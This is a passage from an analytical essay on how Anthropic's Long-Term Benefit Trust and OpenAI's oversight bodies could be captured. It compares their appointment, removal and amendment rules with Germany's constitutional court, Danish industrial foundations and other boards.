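Employees might use this power well. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they may notice a foolish or captured trust before outsiders do. Requiring their support also prevents the founders from abolishing the trust alone. But most employees at a company like Anthropic own stock or expect to, and management decides whom to hire. If Anthropic's trust-elected directors dismissed Dario Amodei, angry employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and could also use their votes against the trust.

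The strength of this check depends on the size of the majority required in each group and on whether founders and employees can replace individual trustees or must change the trust's powers as a whole. Anthropic has announced how trustees join the trust but not whether anyone can remove one during a term. The other trustees rarely need such a power, because terms last one year and they can decline to re-elect a colleague. If outsiders could remove trustees at will, the trust would be much less independent than its election rules suggest.

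The prospectus also covers the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. Reuters reports that Anthropic's rules would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public purpose, even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. But that holder could choose directors who interpreted this legal duty loosely.

### When the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Five founders would have to leave first, which could take decades. Until then, departures concentrate control of the share. Directing its 50.1% of the general votes takes four founders if all seven remain, but only two if three remain.

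Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three classes of similar size, with directors serving staggered three-year terms. Class A holders will then elect directors to the three seats the trust does not control. A hostile investor still couldn't gain a board majority this way, because the trust would elect the other four directors.

Staggered terms would therefore protect Anthropic most if the trust had also lost its power. Seven directors could be split into classes of two, two and three, so an investor would have to win at least two annual elections to gain a majority of four seats. No bidder did this in the study of 92 hostile bids.

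Longer terms could also keep a bad board in place longer. According to the prospectus, the trust can generally remove the directors it elects. If it keeps this power after the founders leave, a reformed trust could replace bad directors immediately. But if Delaware's default rule for staggered boards applied, the trust would need cause to remove directors, and those chosen by a captured trust could stay for up to three years after new trustees took over.

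### How few changes could alter the board's majority

Suppose the board votes 4–3 to delay the release of a risky model, with the trust's four directors in the majority. New trustees who favour release could reverse the result by replacing only one of those four. Under the charter in force before the offering, they could have just left one of the trust's seats empty, because the chief executive would have broken the 3–3 tie.

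Now suppose that all seven directors favour release and new trustees want a delay. They would have to replace all four of the trust's directors, since the other three could outvote any smaller number. The table shows how long each change would take under different rules, assuming that at least one of the trust's seats comes up for election every year:

| What the new trustees want | Directors to replace | Trust can remove directors at will | Trust must wait for annual elections | Trust must wait for staggered terms to end |
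|---|---|---|---|---|
| To side with the other three directors | 1 | A single vote of the trustees | Up to 1 year | Up to 1 year |
| To outvote the other three directors | 4 | A single vote of the trustees | Up to 1 year | 2 to 3 years |

The trust is therefore much easier to turn towards the founders than against them. This is partly unavoidable because any narrow majority can lose control when one member changes sides. If the trust elected five directors on a board of eight, the founders' side would need two replacements instead of one to gain control, provided that ties counted against it.

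A new group would first need control of the trust, which had four trustees and one empty seat as of October 2026. If the trust decides by majority vote, a group with no allies among the trustees would have to fill the empty seat and then replace two of the four. Five trustees have left in a little over three years, or about 0.44 departures per trustee per year. At that rate, two of the current four would leave within about 16 months on average. Five departures are too few for a reliable estimate, and at half that rate the two departures would take almost three years.

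New trustees do not necessarily form a faction. For a faction to gain a majority on a full five-seat trust, the sitting trustees would have to choose three people who disagreed with them, either by mistake or because the company persuaded them during its consultations. Fewer such choices would be enough if some seats were empty. Fontaine joined in June 2025, and by late January 2026 he and Cuéllar were two of only three trustees. Two appointments in less than eight months had given new trustees a majority on the body that elects most of Anthropic's board, and the trust announced Narasimhan as a director 12 weeks later.

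## Which appointment rules have resisted capture

New trustees gained a majority on Anthropic's trust within months. On Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down laws, a comparable change would normally take about six years and need the consent of rival parties. Appointment rules can make that much difference, but each has a drawback, usually deadlock or lock-in. The most useful evidence comes from cases where someone tried to take control, because we learn little from rules nobody has tested.

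### Several appointing authorities

If three unconnected authorities each appoint a third of a board, a faction has to capture two of them to gain a majority. Suppose the faction has a 20% chance of capturing each authority within a decade. Its chance of capturing at least two is about 10%, half what it would be if a single authority appointed the whole board. But if its chance of capturing each authority is 60%, its chance of capturing at least two is 65%, so splitting the appointments slightly increases the risk.

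This calculation assumes that each appointing authority is captured independently of the others. New College of Florida formally had two main appointing authorities, the governor and the state university system's Board of Governors, but the governor also appoints most of the Board of Governors.

Germany's arrangement comes closer to real independence. The Federal Constitutional Court has 16 judges in two panels of eight. The Bundestag, the directly elected house of parliament, elects half of each panel, and the Bundesrat, where the state governments vote, elects the other half. The states hold their elections at different times, so winning one national election does not give a party control of both chambers.

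Anthropic's company board also has two appointing authorities, since the trust and the founders together elect every director, as Popular AI points out. Within the trust, only the trustees appoint new trustees. Adding a second appointing authority would make it harder for the trustees to drift in the same direction, but also harder to know whom to blame for a bad appointment.

### Confirmation by a second body

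A confirming body can reject a candidate but usually cannot choose one. In Virginia, the Senate kept a governor's appointees off university boards, and one of those boards then lost its quorum.

A supermajority requirement has a similar effect, because it gives a large minority a veto. German constitutional judges need two thirds of the vote in whichever chamber elects them, and the main parties have long taken turns proposing candidates whom the others can accept. This filters out judges whom a major party considers extreme, which fits the mathematical result that higher thresholds limit how far a committee can drift.

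The same two-thirds rule can stall appointments when the minority grows. In the Bundestag elected in February 2025, the governing parties and the Greens had 413 of 630 seats, seven short of two thirds. On 11 July a planned vote on three judges collapsed after Christian Democrats objected to Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor whom their Social Democratic partners had proposed. Her supporters blamed a misleading campaign about her views on abortion. She withdrew in August, and the Bundestag elected three judges on 25 September. The rule kept out a candidate whom many members of a governing party opposed, but it also let a disputed account of her views decide the outcome.

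Anthropic restrains its trust through an unusual kind of confirmation. One of the trust's four seats on the company's board belongs to a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a TechCrunch article. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or the trust's removal of that director without cause, and can send the decision to a vote of employees.

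The trust needs all four of its directors to outvote the other three, so a dispute over the designated seat could decide who controls the board. Trustees who wanted to replace all four might succeed in replacing only three. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, so a manager the board oversees has a say in whether to challenge the trust. Employees could still side with the trustees, and the employees' vote would be a useful check if the trust chose someone plainly unsuitable.

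### Long terms without reappointment

German constitutional judges serve for 12 years or until they turn 68, whichever comes first, and cannot serve again. On average a seat opens at least every nine months, so the two chambers together fill about a third of the court during a four-year parliamentary term.

Long terms make it slower for an appointing authority to replace a board's members, but early departures undo much of the benefit. Governors of the US Federal Reserve have 14-year terms but stay for about half that time on average. A ban on reappointment removes one reason to please the appointing authority. Members may still hope for a job at the organisation they oversee, so the ban works better with a waiting period before they can take one.

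Long terms also prolong mistakes. If a faction filled every vacancy for eight years on a board with staggered 12-year terms, it would keep at least half the seats for six years after losing power.

Anthropic's trustees have renewable one-year terms, almost the opposite of the German design. If the trust went wrong, a majority of trustees could correct it quickly, but dissenters need their colleagues' votes every year to keep their seats.

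### Removal only for cause

In two rulings in June 2026, the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook keep her seat at the Federal Reserve under the kind of protection against removal that Rebecca Slaughter lost at the Federal Trade Commission. Cook could still lose her seat, because the officials who want to remove her are also investigating her.

In Germany, the president can dismiss a member of the Constitutional Court for serious misconduct only if two thirds of the judges agree. Politicians therefore cannot remove a judge on invented grounds by themselves, but the judges may be tempted to protect a colleague.

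A charter that protects board members from removal also has to stop the organisation's managers from forcing them out by rewriting the rules on who may serve, as happened at Ben & Jerry's.

Even when removal for cause works, it usually also protects directors who are ineffective or who have slowly come to agree with management about everything, because neither counts as misconduct.

### A fixed number of seats

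Fixing the number of seats prevents a faction from packing a board, as long as the faction cannot change the number. Hungary's parliament enlarged its constitutional court from 11 judges to 15 in 2011, when Viktor Orbán's party had the two-thirds majority it needed to rewrite the constitution. Dartmouth's trustees added eight seats to their own board in a single vote.

Until December 2024, a simple majority in Germany could have done much the same, because an ordinary statute set the number of judges. After watching governments in Hungary and Poland take over their constitutional courts, lawmakers moved the number of judges, the court's two-panel structure, the 12-year term and the ban on re-election into Germany's constitution, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers to change.

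The two-thirds rule for electing judges remains in the ordinary statute, so a simple majority can change it. This helps if a minority blocks every candidate, but it also lets a majority that wants to capture the court lower the threshold and choose judges alone. The new protections would then apply to those judges.

Fixing a board's size has smaller drawbacks than most other protections against capture. A board that lacks some expertise has to wait for a vacancy or hire an adviser, which is rarely a serious problem.

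### Deadlines and fallback rules for vacancies

Several of these protections cause empty seats, so they need a rule for what happens when nobody fills one. Germany has three such rules:

- A judge whose term has ended stays until a successor takes over.
- If the responsible chamber is slow, the court suggests candidates, though the chamber may choose someone else.
- Since the 2024 amendment, if the chamber still fails to elect anyone within a set period, the other chamber may do so.

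The first two rules helped in 2025. The court kept working during the dispute over Brosius-Gersdorf, and one of the three judges elected in September, Günter Spinner, had been on the court's own list. The third rule remains untested because the Bundestag acted before the Bundesrat used its new power. It seems well suited to the problem, because a party that can block judges in the Bundestag may have no votes in the Bundesrat. The far-right AfD, the largest opposition party in the Bundestag, was in no state government in 2025, so it had no votes there. The US National Labor Relations Board had no comparable rule and went almost 11 months without a quorum.

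Every fallback for a late appointment gives someone a reason to stall. If members stay on until they are replaced, their allies gain from delay. One Democrat on the US Federal Election Commission stayed almost 18 years past the end of her term. If the remaining members choose the replacement, the majority gains from delay. Letting another authority choose works only if the people causing the delay don't control that authority too.

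Anthropic's trust would benefit from a deadline for filling its seats on the company's board. One of those seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in late October, 凤凰网 reports. An outside body could fill any seat that the trust left empty for six months. The founders should not have this right, because they could gain a seat by persuading trustees to wait.

### Outside consent, enforcement and publication

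The best evidence for requiring outside consent to amendments comes from the Missouri Baptist agencies, which provide a nearly controlled comparison. They broke away from the same convention at about the same time, and the convention won only against those whose charters required its consent.

Foundations control many of Denmark's large companies, and under Danish law a foundation's board cannot change the founder's charter without permission from a public authority. This protects the founder's purpose from later directors, but it can also preserve a purpose that no longer makes sense. Anthropic's trust holds a share with no expiry date, as Lichtenberg notes, so a bad rule about that share could also last a long time if many people had to agree to change it.

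Consent clauses need someone who can enforce them in court. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue to enforce OpenAI's commitments, whereas the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could not sue over the social mission. But public officials have many other cases and may pursue a company for political reasons.

Anthropic relies more on its shareholders. Delaware allows shareholders who own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation's stock, or $2 million worth if that is less, to sue over how directors balance profit and public purpose. Many investors could meet that threshold after the public offering, but they would find it hard to win because directors satisfy the law if a decision is informed, disinterested and not irrational. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company had wide leeway to decide how to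 measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes costly.

Publishing the rules makes enforcement easier, because outsiders cannot object to a breach of a rule they have never seen. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to disclose so little. But there is little evidence that publication stops capture by itself. Paige Patterson told a reporter about the Southern Baptist plan in 1980, and the plan succeeded anyway, partly because the organisers had studied the bylaws. Publishing the rules still takes little effort, and it is most useful when readers have the power to act on what they learn.

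### What foundation-owned companies add

The longest record of a mission-bound body controlling a business comes from industrial foundations, which have no owners and hold a controlling stake in a company. Such foundations control Carlsberg, Maersk and Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and colleagues found that foundation-controlled Danish companies tend to live longer, borrow less and replace their managers less often than other companies. Founders may have been more likely to set up foundations for companies that were already sound, so foundation control may not explain all of these differences.

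Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also compared foundation-owned companies with one another and found that they did better financially when their foundations kept more distance from management, for example by sharing fewer directors with the company. At OpenAI, by contrast, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The Danish result is a correlation and concerns profits, not safety, but it weakens the argument that a foundation needs shared directors to oversee a company well.

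A foundation recently used its power at Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the company's shares but 77% of the votes. In 2025, after the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation wanted to replace more of the board than the sitting directors would accept. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. A shareholders' meeting elected the foundation's candidates on 14 November. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company too.

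The foundation thought the old board had responded too slowly to changes in the American market. On this view, a long-term owner rightly corrected a failing board. But other investors, who owned most of the shares, lost seven directors whose independence was supposed to protect them, and Sørensen now leads both the company's board and the body that oversees it. The case is good evidence that a foundation with enough votes can replace a company's board, but not that it will do so at the expense of profit, since the dispute was about how to restore the company's growth.

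The foundation also had a financial stake in the company, like OpenAI's Foundation but unlike Anthropic's trustees. Such a stake may tempt overseers to favour growth, but it also gives them a reason to monitor the company.

### Can any rules hold against money and talent?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have restrained the wrong people. It starts with a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies abandon social aims. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting more. Shareholders who dislike pollution may still sell, because they don't feel responsible for an outcome that their shares alone won't decide. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore raise profits the same way before a bidder can.

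Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from shareholders, for instance through special voting shares or entrenched boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done something like this. The Harvard chapter objects that AI companies also depend on what it calls "superstakeholders", such as employees and large technology companies with a stake in future profits. These groups can influence a company without votes on its board by withholding skilled work or computing power, which AI companies need more than most companies do.

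OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 fits this argument closely. Nobody could remove the directors, but they gave way when employees threatened to walk out. A board with 12-year terms and full protection against removal would have faced the same threat.

The chapter goes further and predicts that governance rules "will continue to fail", which is harder to support from one crisis. It appeared in March 2025, two months before OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in control after talks with the attorneys general. Investors and employees had strong financial reasons to prefer the original plan, but public officials still influenced the outcome. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee says it has also asked for models to be delayed, and the staff did not revolt. Investors and employees seem able to defeat a board in an open confrontation that threatens the company's survival, but many safety decisions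 are smaller than that.

Anthropic has given employees a formal role through the vote on the designated director. This could make a walkout less likely, because staff who object would have a lawful way to resist. It also gives people whose wealth depends on the share price some power over the trust, which is the influence the chapter warns about. The chapter recommends that companies design their rules around everyone paid in equity. This might mean tying less of employees' pay to the share price, which would be expensive when rivals offer stock.

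Fan and Nguyen (2025) compare OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. They conclude that the novel structures are full of conflicts and propose a law requiring every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Investors in startups usually demand board seats and can influence who runs the company, so founders who want such a committee may struggle to keep it without legal support. A legal requirement would also stop a company from dissolving its committee after unwelcome advice, and would apply to competitors that never wanted one.

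US law already requires listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, so the idea has a precedent. But if the board chooses the committee's members, whoever captures the board also captures the committee. The law would need to cover appointments, removal, staff and which decisions the committee must approve. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's own framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the safety committee can intervene. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him that he had not seen an explicit requirement for Anthropic's board to make such decisions.

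Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School raise almost the opposite concern from the one in the Harvard chapter. In an abstract that LexBlog reproduced, they warn against "self-appointed mission guardians" who can override investors. They say that only Ben & Jerry's had tried this before, and that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. That is a single case, and the company's independent directors blame its parent company for the breakdown. Still, every protection discussed here has the drawback Fried and Reiter identify, because rules that stop a faction from replacing good guardians also stop anyone from replacing bad ones. Frazier made a similar point when he called Anthropic's reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

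### How the AI oversight bodies compare

The table rates the rules for each body's own seats. A rule rated "strong" would stop or seriously obstruct a faction that already had a majority on the body, one rated "partial" would slow the faction down or expose it, and one rated "weak" would do little. Some ratings depend on older documents because the companies have not published all the current terms.

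| Design choice | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several appointing authorities | Weak: trustees choose their successors | Weak: directors appear to choose one another | Weak: a committee of the Foundation's board, with no outside appointing authority known |
| Confirmation by a second body | Weak: trustees consult Anthropic, which has no known veto | Weak: none known | Weak: none known |
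| Long, non-renewable terms | Weak: one year, renewable | Not public | Not public |
| Removal only for cause | Not public for removal during a term; colleagues can decline to re-elect a trustee each year | Weak if the old rule still applies, since a majority could remove a director | Not public |
| Fixed size | Partial: designed for five; whether the number can change is not public | Weak: grew from nine to 11 within a year | Weak: the attorneys general's conditions set no size |
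| Deadlines and fallback for vacancies | Weak: no deadline known, and never full since December 2023 | Weak: none known | Not public |
| Amendment only with outside consent | Partial: the 2023 terms usually required the board or stockholders to agree; current terms not fully public | Partial: California must agree to end its memorandum but gets only notice of other major changes | Partial: California gets notice of material changes to its authority, but not of changes in membership |
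| Outside enforcement | Weak: the 2023 terms gave this role to the company and long-standing stockholders | Strong: attorneys general can go to court | Partial: attorneys general can defend its powers but do not control its membership |
| Publication of the rules | Partial: charter and prospectus public; trust agreement undisclosed as of 22 October 2026 | Partial: memorandum public; directors' terms not public | Weak: the 2024 resolution defining its authority is not public |
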